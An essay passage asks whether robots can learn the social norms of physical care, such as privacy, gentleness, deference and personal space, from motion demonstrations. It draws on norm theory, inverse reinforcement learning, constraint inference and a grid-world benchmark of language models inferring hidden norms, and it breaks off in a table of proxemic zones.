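# Can motion demonstrations convey the social norms of caring for people?

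## Care norms and motion demonstrations

In learning from demonstration, a person programs a robot by showing it a task instead of writing instructions. The robot's software uses a motion demonstration, which is a recording of someone doing the task. The recording may include body movement, robot joint positions, video, contact force or a mixture of these. Interest in using robots for physical care, such as washing, dressing and lifting people, comes partly from a shortage of staff. *Designing for Caregiving* (Stegner and Mutlu, 2022) cites a projection that the United States will be short of 355,000 caregivers by 2040.

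A carer is anyone, professional or relative, who gives physical help to another person, the care recipient. Finishing the task is only part of the job. Care recipients and other carers have firm expectations about how close the carer comes, how lightly she touches, when she waits and which parts of the body she covers. People seldom state these expectations, so recorded movement is an attractive place to look for them, though it may contain only some of them.

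### A bed bath

In an invented but ordinary case, a carer washes a man in his eighties who has broken his hip and cannot leave his bed. She knocks, waits for his answer and draws the curtain. She tells him she would like to start with his left arm, and he nods. She folds the blanket back from that arm only, supports his elbow and washes from the wrist to the shoulder. When the cloth reaches a bruise, he stiffens. She stops, asks whether it hurts, and continues more gently. She dries and covers the arm before she uncovers anything else. For the wash between his legs, she hands him the cloth, holds up a towel and looks at the window until he tells her he has finished.

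Suppose the room held every sensor a laboratory could fit into it.

| Moment | What the sensors would record | What the two people expect of each other |
|---|---|---|
| She comes to the bed | Her path, her speed, her distance from him | He expects her not to lean over him without a reason. She expects him to let her come close once the washing starts. |
| She washes the bruised arm | The force of the cloth, the speed of the stroke, the tensing of his arm | He expects her to ease off before he has to complain. She expects him to show her somehow if it hurts. |
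| She pauses before folding back the blanket | A gap of two seconds, her words, his nod | He expects a real question, one he could answer with a no. She expects some kind of answer. |
| He washes himself behind the towel | The position of the towel, the direction of her head | He expects her not to look. She expects him to do what he can for himself. |

Nothing in the right-hand column is a movement, though all of it shapes the movements in the middle one.

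Stegner and Mutlu watched and interviewed seven carers at a senior living facility in the American Midwest in 2021. The carers asked permission before doing things and told residents what they were doing, even for tasks the residents could not refuse. One said, "I'm gonna straighten you out, okay?" Another took a resident's temperature and then told her the reading. The study covered only one facility and looked at daily routines in general. Stegner and Mutlu did not interview residents, so the study is better evidence of what carers do than of what residents expect.

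### What counts as a norm

A norm is a group's shared expectation about how people should behave, and breaking it draws disapproval or correction. A care norm is a norm about how to treat a person while physically helping them. A sanction is the visible response to a breach, ranging from a supervisor's formal rebuke to a slight flinch.

In *Norms, Conventions, and the Power of Expectations*, the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri (2014) defines social norms in terms of people's beliefs about one another. A person has *empirical expectations* when she believes that enough of the relevant group follow a rule, and *normative expectations* when she believes that enough of them think she ought to follow it and may sanction her if she does not. A social norm exists where people prefer to follow the rule on condition that they have both kinds of expectation. A convention requires only empirical expectations.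 For example, if everyone on a ward uses the blue cloths for faces, a new carer will do the same simply to fit in with the system.

Bicchieri also distinguishes social norms from moral ones, which people follow whatever others do. "Nobody else bothers" is therefore a more acceptable excuse for breaking a social norm than a moral one. Care norms can be either. A carer who would keep the man covered even on a ward where no one else did is following a moral norm. The broader definition above covers both kinds, because the man expects to be covered either way.

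Several things related to norms look just like them on a recording. One way to tell them apart is to ask what would follow if the carer did something else.

- **Habit.** She always wrings the cloth out twice. If she did it once, nobody would mind. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms* (2011), the example is tooth-brushing, which nearly everyone does each morning without caring whether others do. An account of norms based on behaviour alone could not tell it from a shared rule of fairness.
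- **Preference.** The man likes the heavy blanket on top. Another man would not. Norms, by contrast, set standards of correctness that hold beyond one person's wishes at one moment, as the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science puts it. There can still be a norm *about* preferences, namely that a good carer learns them. The carers whom Stegner and Mutlu interviewed had to do this over time, because no one wrote down such things as which blankets a resident wanted and in what order.
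- **Safety limit.** A cap on force or speed prevents injury, and it holds whatever anyone thinks of it. A robot could stay well under the cap and still scrub the man like a saucepan.
- **Technique.** Supporting the arm at the elbow is a way of washing it without straining the shoulder. If she does it badly, the complaint is that it works badly.

The borders are not clean. Letting an arm drop onto the mattress is poor technique, and it is also rude.

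Psychologists also distinguish between two kinds of norm. *A Focus Theory of Normative Conduct* (Cialdini, Reno and Kallgren, 1990) calls what most people do a descriptive norm and what most people approve of an injunctive norm. The two are easy to confuse because they usually coincide. To separate them, the researchers left handbills on the windscreens of 139 people returning to their cars in a hospital garage, and switched the floor between clean and littered every two hours. In the clean garage, 11% of drivers dropped the handbill on the ground, compared with 41% in the dirty one. Among drivers who had just seen a stranger working with the researchers drop a handbill, the figures were 6% and 54%. There is no reason to think that public disapproval of littering changed with the state of the floor, but a robot trained on film of the dirty garage would have learned from demonstrations in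 which littering was ordinary.

Stegner and Mutlu found that carers in the assisted-living wing often had to leave a resident in the middle of a task to answer someone else's call. A recording of that shift would accurately show the descriptive norm, meaning what carers commonly do, but it would be a bad guide to what the carers, let alone the residents, thought right.

A norm can also influence behaviour when the behaviour it prescribes never appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a study of the Ik, starving hunter-gatherers who hunted alone to avoid sharing their prey. Film of those hunts would show no sharing, yet a norm of sharing explains why they hunted alone. Bicchieri similarly notes that people become aware of the force of deeply absorbed prohibitions only when someone breaks one. A thousand recordings of the bed bath would show the carer not photographing the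 man, but they would also show her not doing countless other things that no norm forbids.

### Knowledge that carers cannot put into words

If carers could write out their norms in full, there would be less need for demonstrations. Polanyi (1962) gave the standard account of why people often can't in *Tacit Knowing*, which describes tacit knowledge as what we know but cannot tell. For example, a cyclist can keep her balance without being able to explain how, and may ride well even if her theory of balance is wrong.

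The explanation depends on two kinds of awareness. We attend to some things directly, and we rely on our awareness of other things to do so. A blindfolded person first using a stick to feel their way around notices it jerking against their palm. With practice, they notice the jerks less and feel the objects at the far end instead. Similarly, the carer attends to the man's arm while relying on the pressure in her own fingers, which she hardly notices. If asked how hard she presses, she may not know. Polanyi thought that attending fully to the fingers would ruin the performance.

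Polanyi also argued that motion studies help in training by picking out some of the elementary acts in a skill, but are always incomplete because the learner still has to find the knack of combining them. This objection applies less to a continuous recording, which shows the coordination, than to a training manual that breaks a skill into pieces. His argument about teaching by example holds up better. He thought such teaching leaves a gap that only the pupil's own intelligent effort can close. When the pupil is a robot, a learning algorithm closes the gap, together with whatever assumptions its designers built in.

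The nursing theorist Patricia Benner described five levels of nursing skill: novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient and expert. Zumstein‐Shaha (2026), in *Benner's Model Guiding Skill and Knowledge Acquisition of Advanced Practice Nurses*, traces the scheme to earlier studies of chess players, pilots and tank crews, and lists giving a bed bath among the examples of practical "knowing how". Novices follow rules that don't take context into account, while experts take in a whole situation at once and act on it, sometimes well before they can explain why. In one example, colleagues tell an experienced nurse that a patient in palliative care is not about to die. The nurse meets the patient, becomes convinced otherwise and calls the family, who arrive in time. She can't talk through her reaction until some hours later.

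Unlike the cyclist's, the knowledge that the nurse cannot put into words here is a reading of another person, and it shows only in what she then does. An expert carer who sees that the man is in low spirits this morning might cut the wash short. The recording would show the short wash but not her reason for it.

Scholars disagree about how much of this is beyond words. Gobet and Chassy judge Benner's theory too simple to account for research on expert intuition, and propose one that links quick perception to slower analytical problem solving. Zumstein‐Shaha also reports Gascoigne and Thornton's view that intuition is factual knowledge so well absorbed that it feels immediate. Interviews suggest that how nurses are asked affects how much they can put into words. For *Practical knowledge of experienced nurses in critical care*, Acebedo-Urdiales, Medina-Noya and Ferré-Grau (2014) interviewed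 13 intensive-care nurses in Catalonia, whom they found by asking colleagues who they would want to look after a close relative. The researchers asked for stories rather than rules, and got a great deal of detail. One nurse described studying how each patient with a breathing tube in the neck shaped words, and staying until she understood. Although no one checked these accounts against what the nurses' hands did, the nurses put into words quite a lot that a list of instructions would have missed.

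### How people make a demonstration

The choice of recording method settles in advance which parts of the bath a robot could ever learn from.

The most direct method is to guide the robot's arm through the task by hand, which roboticists call kinesthetic teaching. The robot can follow the resulting path because it has just done so. But the carer is holding the robot rather than the person being cared for, so the demonstration doesn't record how she would touch that person, and force readings mix her push on the arm with the arm's contact with anything else. *Longitudinal Robot Learning from Demonstration with Care Providers in a Home Environment* (Moorman, Schalkwyk and colleagues, 2026) describes a planned study of this kind, in which nurses, doctors, therapists and family carers will teach household tasks to a pair of robot arms over up to three visits. The planned dataset includes joint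 and gripper paths, the carer's speech, video from the carer's viewpoint and from outside, and three-dimensional scans of the objects. The list does not mention contact force or the responses of a care recipient.

In teleoperation, a person operates the robot from a distance with a controller or a matching set of arms. The recording pairs each command with the robot's sensor readings at that moment, which is convenient for training. But unless the controls push back, the operator cannot feel the skin under the cloth. Someone working through a screen may also talk and wait differently from someone at the bedside.

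Motion capture tracks the carer's body through markers or sensors that she wears. It measures distance, posture and speed well, but it doesn't record pressure, speech or facial expression, and it usually misses any towel she is using. Care is also awkward to record this way because two bodies in close contact tend to hide each other's markers from the cameras.

Video records the towel, the face and the room, and with a microphone it also records the question and the answer. It does not measure force, and it cannot show the hand under the blanket. Care norms also restrict video more than any other method. To protect residents' privacy, Stegner and Mutlu took only written notes during their observations, and when a resident objected to an observer, the researcher waited outside the room. Footage is therefore likely to be scarcest for the moments when privacy matters most.

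Sensor gloves supply what video lacks by recording how the carer's fingers bend and how hard they press. They don't record the rest of the carer's body, or anything the man does except push back. They may also dull the sense of touch the carer relies on. Some caregiving datasets combine methods, but they may use a manikin (a life-size jointed dummy) in place of the man, and a manikin has no preferences about how the towel is used.

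### How a robot learns from a demonstration

*Behavioural cloning*, the most literal of the methods, trains a robot to output the action the demonstrator took in the same situation. If the carer paused for two seconds before folding back the blanket, the robot will tend to do the same. Whether it waits for the nod depends on whether its inputs included the nod and whether the recordings include mornings when no nod came. Moorman and colleagues chose another technique partly because behavioural cloning often performs poorly in situations unlike those in its training data.

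*Inverse reinforcement learning* looks for the goals or penalties that would make the demonstrated behaviour the sensible choice. Suppose a carer walks round the foot of a man's bed when reaching across his face would be shorter. The learner may infer a penalty for being close to a face, and a robot with that penalty could then keep its distance in an unfamiliar room. But other penalties might explain the same walk, such as one for disturbing an oxygen tube that was in the way. The method's limits depend on the mathematics of choosing between such explanations.

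*Constraint inference* identifies forbidden actions from what the demonstrator avoids doing. If a carer never pulls the whole blanket off, even though doing so would save time, the learner infers that she treats it as forbidden. A prohibition is closer in form to a norm than a cost function is. However, the learner must know that the carer could have taken the easier option, and the method cannot by itself show whether she kept the blanket on for the person's modesty or because the room was cold.

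All three produce a robot that does something, but it may be hard to establish what the robot has learnt. In *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, a doctoral thesis on machines that comply with norms, Alcaraz (2026) makes the general point that when a system learns from data or by trial and error, there is no guarantee of what exactly it has learnt.

### Four norms and a question in two parts

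Four care norms from the bed bath make good test cases because they leave very different traces. *Personal space* concerns how near the carer comes and from what direction, and motion sensors measure distance well. (The study of the distances people keep and their meaning is called proxemics.) *Gentleness* concerns how she touches the man, so it depends on force and on his reaction to it. *Deference* means asking, waiting and giving way. It depends on how her movement relates to his answer, so a recording of her alone is of little use. *Privacy* concerns what she covers and what she avoids looking at, so much of it consists of actions she does not take.

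For each norm, one can ask whether the recording contains the information needed to learn it, and whether a learner can extract that information. A motion-capture file with no force channel lacks the information for gentleness, and a better algorithm cannot supply it. Recordings also lack the information when two different norms would have produced the same movements, for instance if the man said yes every time and the carer's waiting never made a difference. These problems call for other sensors or other situations. If the recordings include mornings when the man said no and the carer put the cloth down, but the robot still learns only a two-second pause, it has failed to extract the information and needs a better way of learning.

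## Inferring a norm from behaviour that complies with it

The argument for teaching care norms by demonstration has three premises: carers follow the norms, following them changes how carers move, and a learner with enough recordings of that movement can infer the norms from it. If all three are true, nobody has to write the norms down. A developer can record good carers at work, and the robot will learn the norms along with the technique.

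The argument would be useful in practice if it works, because many methods for teaching norms to software depend on seeing someone break a norm and be punished for it. *Norm Identification through Plan Recognition* (Oren and Meneguzzi, 2020) points out that such methods have little evidence to learn from in a community that mostly complies. A month of recordings from a well-run ward might not contain a single rebuke for leaving a patient uncovered, so a robot there would have to learn mostly from carers doing the right thing.

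The first premise is sometimes false, because carers in a hurry break their own norms. The second fails for any norm that doesn't affect movement. Even if carers always followed their norms and the sensors missed nothing, the third premise would be doubtful, because the same movement can comply with several norms at once.

### Twenty baths in a cold room

A carer drapes a towel over a man whenever she washes him. The learner considers two explanations, that she does it for his modesty or to keep him warm. The room is cold, and either motive would lead her to cover him with probability 0.95 rather than 1, because the towels are occasionally all in the laundry. The learner starts with no reason to prefer either explanation, so the odds are even.

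Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in light of evidence, multiplies the odds between two explanations by the ratio of the observation's probability under one to its probability under the other. For each covered bath, that ratio is 0.95 / 0.95, or 1, so observing twenty baths, or any larger number, leaves the odds unchanged.

The next bath is on a hot afternoon. A carer who cares about modesty would still cover the man with probability 0.95, but one who cares only about warmth would do so with probability 0.2. The carer covers him, so the odds move to 0.95 against 0.2, or about 83% for modesty and 17% for warmth. If she covered him again on a second hot afternoon, the probability of modesty would rise to about 96%. If she had left him uncovered on the first, it would have dropped to about 6%. Either observation teaches the learner more than any number of baths in which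 both kinds of carer would act the same way.

The warm room separates only those explanations that disagree about warm rooms. Perhaps the carer learned to use a towel in training and no longer thinks about it. Adding habit as a third explanation, with all three equally likely at the start, gives this:

| Why she covers him | Probability of covering, cold room | Probability of covering, warm room | Belief after twenty cold baths | Belief after one warm bath as well |
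|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modesty | 0.95 | 0.95 | 33% | 45% |
| Habit | 0.95 | 0.95 | 33% | 45% |
| Warmth | 0.95 | 0.2 | 33% | 10% |

Telling modesty from habit would require a different kind of variation in the recordings, such as a man who says he would rather do without the towel. A carer thinking of his dignity would probably put it aside, while one acting from habit might use it anyway. But somebody has to think of the rival explanation before they can arrange a bath to test it.

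### The ambiguity of rewards

Inverse reinforcement learning has the same problem in a general form. The method represents a person's goals as a *reward function*, which assigns a number to every action in every situation, and their behaviour as a *policy*, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. The learner knows the policy, or estimates it from recordings, and looks for the reward function. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) described all the reward functions for which a given policy is best.

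The set of reward functions that fit the carer's behaviour is large, for reasons that *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) sets out. If every action earned the same reward, all behaviour would be equally good, including the carer's. Multiplying every reward by ten would not change what she did. These are mostly nuisances, but it is a serious problem that two quite different reward functions can each make the observed behaviour the best available, as rewarding modesty and rewarding warmth do in the cold room.

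Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much remains unknown when people choose better actions more often but not always. Their counting argument is easy to follow with a toy bath that has ten situations and three possible actions in each. The reward function then consists of 30 numbers. Perfect knowledge of the carer's policy supplies only 20 independent ones, because the three probabilities in each situation must add up to 1. Ten numbers remain free, one for each situation. Cao and colleagues proved that any choice of those ten yields a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly:

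reward(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (the average of v over the situations that follow)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the carer takes action a in situation s, λ measures how random her choices are, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. The function v gives the value of being in a situation, including everything expected to follow from it. The recordings determine the first term but leave v free to take any values.

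An observer cannot tell how much a person values an action in itself and how much they value its consequences. The carer may cover the man's arm because leaving it bare is wrong in itself, or because he would otherwise be cold and irritable in ten minutes. More recordings of the same kind do not help. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) attributes the failure to the structure of the problem rather than to any particular method of estimation, because two rewards that produce the same behaviour also produce the same data.

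Whether this matters depends on what the robot is for. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) distinguishes two uses of an inferred reward. Understanding a person's intentions requires the true reward, but imitating the person can work with a false one if it leads to the right actions. This is a good defence of demonstrations, since a robot that has learned to cover a man with a towel keeps him covered even if it has inferred the wrong reason for doing so.

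The reply works while conditions stay the same. In every recording, the man ends up covered when the carer draws the towel across, so a reward for drawing the towel across and a reward for his being covered fit the data equally well. But a robot whose gripper sometimes drops the towel could earn the full reward for drawing it across with a sweeping movement that leaves him bare.

Skalse and Abate proved that when the way actions lead to outcomes changes, even in a single situation, reward functions that fitted the original behaviour equally well can disagree by as much as 1 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst case, and a particular learned reward may still transfer well. Skalse and Abate also note that inverse reinforcement learning can make imitation more robust in unfamiliar conditions. But a robot arm differs from a human one in grip, reach and speed, so a robot trained on human carers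 faces changed conditions from the start.

Demonstrations also leave a gap that makes prohibitions hard to learn. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that the data do not determine rewards for situations the demonstrator never enters. If the recordings never show a carer with a half-washed man and a visitor at the open door, they are consistent with any reward for that situation. The robot's behaviour there will depend on how its software fills in the missing reward.

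One remedy is more varied evidence. Cao and colleagues showed that a reward can be recovered up to a constant if the learner observes behaviour under it in two sufficiently different environments. The warm-room bath is an example of this. Their proof assumes that the learner knows the policy exactly and that the person's reward is the same in both environments. A more common remedy, according to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), is to add assumptions until only one reward is left. But if modesty and warmth fit equally well and an assumption picks warmth, the norm comes from the designer rather than the carer.

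### Copying the wrong cue

Behavioural cloning faces the same difficulty when it has to determine which of its inputs matter, even though it doesn't infer the reasons for the behaviour it copies.

The standard example comes from *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019), which describes two networks trained to drive by copying a person. One receives the whole view, including the dashboard, and the other receives the same view with the dashboard masked. Both match the recorded driving closely, but only the second drives well on the road. The dashboard has a light that comes on when the driver brakes, and the first network has learned to brake when the light is on, so it treats an effect of braking as its cause. *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) notes that this is also called the latching problem,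 because the learner latches on to traces of what the person was already doing.

Something similar could easily happen at the bedside. When the man nods, the carer takes hold of the edge of the blanket and folds it back a moment later. In the recordings, her hand on the blanket predicts the folding better than his nod does, because it comes closer in time and shows more clearly on camera. A robot could learn to fold back the blanket whenever its own gripper is resting on the edge. It would then match the recordings nearly perfectly without asking the man's permission.

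Adding sensors to a room may not solve causal confusion, because extra information can make the robot perform worse by giving it more misleading cues. De Haan and colleagues added a record of the previous action to several standard control tasks and video games. The networks that received it either needed many more demonstrations to do as well or failed completely. The researchers also cite an earlier driving study by Wang and colleagues, in which a network that could see the car's recent path predicted the human driver better than one that could not. When it drove the car, however, it covered only a little over half the distance (about 145 against 269) and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4).

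The second is that the usual check does not reveal the mistake. Developers hold back some recordings and test how well the robot predicts them. The wrong cue and the right one still occur together in those recordings, so a robot that has learned the wrong cue passes. *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues, 2023) describes this as low error on the demonstrations and poor performance once the learner acts on its own.

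Several remedies add information to the recordings. De Haan and colleagues train one network that can act on any subset of the inputs. With ten candidate cues there are 1,024 subsets. They then narrow these down, either by letting the network act on different subsets and seeing which earns the most reward, or by asking the expert what to do in situations where the subsets lead to different actions. Testing 1,024 ideas of consent on a man with a broken hip would be unacceptable, which leaves asking the expert. Pfrommer and colleagues avoid questioning the expert by varying the starting conditions and identifying the inputs that do not influence the expert. They tested this on two simple simulated control tasks, but it is harder to see how to vary a starting condition such as a man's mood.

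Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues (2025), in *CIVIL*, let the teacher indicate reasons directly. In their example, a bowl always stands next to the coffee cup, and a robot trained in the ordinary way may learn to reach for the place beside the bowl. If someone then takes the bowl away, the robot can no longer make coffee. With CIVIL, the teacher puts physical markers on the objects that matter and says what she is attending to. Robots trained this way did better in new arrangements, and people spent less time in total teaching them. The method is promising for care norms triggered by something visible, such as the bruise that the carer avoids. The teacher can't put a marker on the man's embarrassment, but she could mention it.

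### What the carer could have done instead

Constraint inference learns more from compliant behaviour because it compares what the carer did with what she might have done. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) starts with a model of the task and a reward that is assumed to be known, such as finishing quickly. It assumes that a person picks a path with probability proportional to exp(reward), so better paths are more likely but people sometimes take worse ones. The learner then looks for the prohibition that makes the recorded paths most probable.

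Suppose a bath has only two paths, one where the carer covers the man and one where she leaves him uncovered. Covering him takes time, so it has a reward of 1, and leaving him uncovered has a reward of 2. Since exp(1) is about 2.72 and exp(2) about 7.39, a carer free to do either would cover him 2.72 / (2.72 + 7.39), or 27%, of the time. If something rules out leaving him uncovered, she covers him every time.

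One covered bath is weak evidence of a prohibition, because it would happen 27% of the time without one. Ten in a row would happen by chance about once in 500,000 attempts, so even a learner that initially gave the prohibition one chance in a thousand would end up favouring it by about 500 to 1. Unlike the baths in the cold room, these add up as evidence, because the two hypotheses give each one a different probability. Demonstrations can therefore give strong evidence that *something* keeps the carer from leaving the man uncovered.

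Demonstrations do not show what keeps behaviour within a limit. Scobee and Sastry give the example of a car that never exceeds 100 km/h or accelerates faster than 4 m/s². A speed limit explains the first and a weak engine explains the second, but the method records both as the same kind of constraint. A norm is like the speed limit because it forbids something the person is able to do. The carer may keep the man covered out of respect, or because the blanket is stuck under the mattress.

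The strength of the evidence also depends on the assumed rewards. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that different combinations of reward and constraint can account for the same demonstrations, which is why these methods generally treat the reward as known. However, nobody has a reliable table of what carers find rewarding. Suppose the carer finds covering the man worthwhile, and the true reward for doing so is 5 instead of 1. With no prohibition, she would cover him 95% of the time, and ten covered baths in a row would have a probability of 62%. The evidence for a prohibition would then fall from half a million to one to less than two to one.

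Scobee and Sastry offer a way to obtain one. They recorded people walking across an empty space, learned a reward from those walks, and then used new recordings to detect an obstacle that had since appeared. A care study might record carers washing a manikin and then a person, and compare the two. This could identify the adjustments carers make for someone who can feel cold or embarrassed, although the difference would be smaller for carers trained to treat the manikin as a patient.

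A more basic limit is that the method can find only prohibitions on actions that would have been rewarding. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the learner rules out only the paths that would have earned a high reward and that the experts still did not take. If it ruled out everything the experts left undone, the robot would treat every unused corner of the room as forbidden. Uncovering the man saves time, so if a carer never does it, the learner has evidence of a norm against it. The learner gets no such evidence about photographing him, because that saves no time.

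The method is also brittle because the learner can find a constraint only if every demonstration respects it. A single bath in which the towel slid to the floor would rule out the prohibition.

Oren and Meneguzzi use a similar comparison without the probabilities. Their learner has a shared library of plans containing the possible ways to carry out each task. It observes a run, infers the goal, and generates the other plans that would have reached that goal from the same start. Anything that appears in those plans but not in the observed one becomes a possible prohibition, while anything the person did is permanently ruled out as one. For obligations, the learner starts with every conceivable obligation and removes those that a run fails to meet. In their example, an observer might infer that travellers from Aberdeen to Paris must not change in London, because that route exists and nobody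 uses it.

The basic version assumes that nobody breaks a norm, and an extension allows for occasional violations. Even with perfect compliance, only some of the regularities on the final list are norms. The carer's habit of wringing out the cloth twice would stay on the list of possible obligations, alongside covering the man. Simpler methods have the same weakness. Alcaraz reviews a family of them that count behaviours and treat any above a certain frequency as a potential norm. Counting finds only descriptive norms, and Alcaraz describes detecting prohibitions without enforcement as challenging.

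Some norms need a richer language than a list of forbidden states. "Keep him covered until he has agreed" concerns the order of events, and a penalty attached to a single moment cannot express it unless the robot also keeps track of whether he has agreed. In *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017), Kasenberg and Scheutz searched for rules in temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always", "eventually" and "until", that the demonstrated behaviour satisfies better than other behaviour would. In later work they learned from demonstrations how much weight a person gives to each of several conflicting norms. A nurse could, with a little help, read the resulting rule and object to it, which is an advantage over a learned reward function. The demonstrations in these studies came from small artificial worlds, however, and "always cover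 him" and "always cover him when it is cold" would still fit demonstrations from the cold room equally well.

### An artificial community with hidden rules

The mathematics shows what no learner can do with certain data, but we need experiments to find out how well current AI systems use the evidence they have. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) opens with a new member of staff at a care home who has to work out the unwritten rules, such as where to walk without disturbing residents and when it is acceptable to change the television channel. It then tests whether language models can do something comparable in a simulated community.

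NormGym is a grid world, a map of squares on which characters move one step at a time. Its ten maps include a café, a hospital and a library. Six to ten characters carry out their activities under a hidden norm, and the model controls a newcomer with its own task, such as taking a seat and then leaving. Every norm is arbitrary, so that the model cannot simply recall it from its training text. One norm requires everyone to leave by the left door, and another forbids anyone to move on two turns in a row. Of the 50 norms, 12 restrict where characters may go, 11 concern how or when they may move, 16 set the shape of a queue, and 11 govern shared resources such as seats.

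Breaking a norm is physically possible, but the offender immediately receives a red X for one step as a public sanction and loses 20 points. Each completed goal earns 10 points. At least one background character does not know the norm, so the newcomer sees both compliance and sanctions.

The model has 200 steps in the café to learn the norm, and it records its current hypothesis at each step. It then uses its final hypothesis, which it cannot revise, in six test runs, three in the café and three on an unfamiliar map. The researchers arranged the tests so that the shortest route always breaks the norm. *Joint success* means finishing the whole task without violating the norm.

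| Learner | Joint success, familiar map | Joint success, unfamiliar map |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.3% | 51.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.0% | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.0% | 16.7% |
| Best of four smaller open models | 3.3% | 4.0% |
| Best network trained by trial and error | 12.7% | 2.0% |
| Best human result for each norm | 88.0% | 88.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, told the norm | 90.7% | 88.7% |

The last row shows that GPT-5.6 Sol nearly always followed the norm once it knew it, so most of its failures came from not having worked the norm out. The tasks were not too hard either, since Claude Opus 5 completed 95.7% of its goals. For the human figure, fifty people each tried two norms from a set of 25, and the researchers report the best result for each norm to confirm that people could solve the problems. An average person would presumably score lower.

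Li and colleagues also tracked the models' written beliefs, using GPT-5.6 Sol to grade each one against the true norm. Human raters mostly agreed with the grades. In the stronger models, beliefs improved quickly during roughly the first 50 steps, then levelled off well short of the true norm. They improved most after the model's own violations, less after it saw someone else sanctioned, and hardly at all after others complied. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol inferred that characters must stay more than six squares away from members of other groups. Over the next 56 steps, it saw others make 173 moves that broke this imaginary rule without penalty. It revised this belief only when it received a red X itself. Most human participants, by contrast, reported relying on watching others, or equally on watching others and on their own mistakes.

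Those 173 moves also show that compliant behaviour can correct a belief that is too strict, because an unpunished action is evidence that the action is allowed. Compliant behaviour is much less useful for correcting a belief that is too lax, because a learner that thinks everything is allowed won't be surprised when people behave well. To correct a lax belief, the learner has to notice that people are going out of their way to comply, as constraint inference does, or see what happens when someone breaks the norm.

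The models also made up norms. When the researchers broke Claude Opus 5's final beliefs into separate rules, 43% were spurious, meaning that the true norm neither stated nor implied them. In one case the model correctly described how to queue but added an exit route and several no-go areas. GPT-5.6 Sol usually did not copy irrelevant behaviour. The researchers took eight norms it had solved perfectly and gave all the background characters an irrelevant shared habit, such as pausing after every step. The model still scored 100% on six.

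Training helped only a little. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model on some of the norms and tested it on others of the same type. Its joint success rose from zero to 13.7% at best, and it still learned almost nothing from watching others.

NormGym tests language models in a grid world, not robots learning movement, and it involves no physical care. Its networks trained by trial and error learned from their own penalties, not from demonstrations. Some of the differences make NormGym easier than a ward. Its sanctions are immediate and unmistakable, whereas a man who stiffens while being washed may be in pain, cold or offended. Its norms never change, and each fits into one sentence. NormGym is harder in another respect, because a language model cannot guess that everyone must leave by the left door, whereas it has read a great deal about modesty and would not have to infer it from how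 carers use towels. (Other tests, such as NormAct, use familiar norms.) The result is most relevant to the local norms of care, such as a ward's routines or one patient's views on blankets. In NormGym, the strongest models tested learned mainly by making mistakes, and in care the patient would bear the consequences of those mistakes.

### Children who need only one example

Young children appear to infer norms from watching people act, which the models cannot do. Schmidt, Butler, Heinz and Tomasello reported in *Young Children See a Single Action and Infer a Social Norm* (2016) that three-year-olds who had watched an adult perform an unfamiliar action took it to be the right way of doing things, although the adult did nothing to suggest that there was a norm. When a third party later acted differently, the children objected. In a 2011 study, Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello varied how the adult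 behaved. Three-year-olds inferred a norm even when the adult was not teaching them and did not say "this is how it goes". Their inference depended on whether the adult performed the action as something familiar or seemed to be making it up on the spot.

In the 2016 study, one action was enough for children to infer a norm, but no norm existed, so the result gives the third premise less support than it first seems to. Schmidt and colleagues call the children "promiscuous normativists". They learn quickly because they readily assume that what adults do is what one ought to do. This assumption serves them well because they live among people who correct them when they overdo it.

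A designer could build the same readiness into a robot. After one bath, it would then treat the towel as obligatory, and probably the second wringing of the cloth as well. Inferring a norm where there is none is sometimes the safer error, since a man covered without need is usually better off than a man exposed without need. It is not safer in every case, because a robot that had watched a carer wash a man's face for him might insist on doing the same for a woman who can manage by herself. The children's shortcut also leads only to the conclusion that there is a norm, not to whether the towel is for modesty or for warmth, so it gives no guidance on whether the towel is still needed on a hot afternoon.

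Corrections give a robot information that a single action leaves out. *That's Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2018) describes a system for a two-armed robot that learns about property mainly by being stopped and told. In a hypothetical example, a cleaning robot reaches for a mug and hears, "Don't, that's Casey's!" The remark identifies the mug's owner, forbids picking it up and gives the reason. The system infers general rules from several such remarks, and it can also accept a rule directly. It can use rules to infer ownership too. If it already has a rule against throwing away people's belongings, and someone stops it from throwing away an object, it infers that the object probably belongs to somebody.

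The same exchange would settle whether the towel is there for modesty or warmth. Someone can say "Don't, he's shy" or "Don't, he'll get cold" in about a second, and from either remark the robot would learn what it could not learn from twenty baths in a cold room. But people say such things only when a robot is about to make a mistake or has just made one, and by then the man may already be uncovered.

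## Personal space

Personal space is the area around a person that others should not enter without a reason or an invitation. It ought to be the easiest of the four norms in the bed bath to learn from recordings, since roboticists already have many hours of data on people and robots passing each other in corridors and on pavements. But a carer has to enter a person's personal space to wash them, so it is unclear how much of what a robot learns from people passing each other would be useful at a bedside.

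### Hall's zones

The anthropologist Edward T. Hall, who coined the word *proxemics*, divided the space around a person into four zones.

| Zone | Distance from the person | Who usually enters it |
|---|---|---|
| Intimate | Up to 0.46 m | Partners, family, close friends |
| Personal | 0.46 to 1.2 m | Friends |
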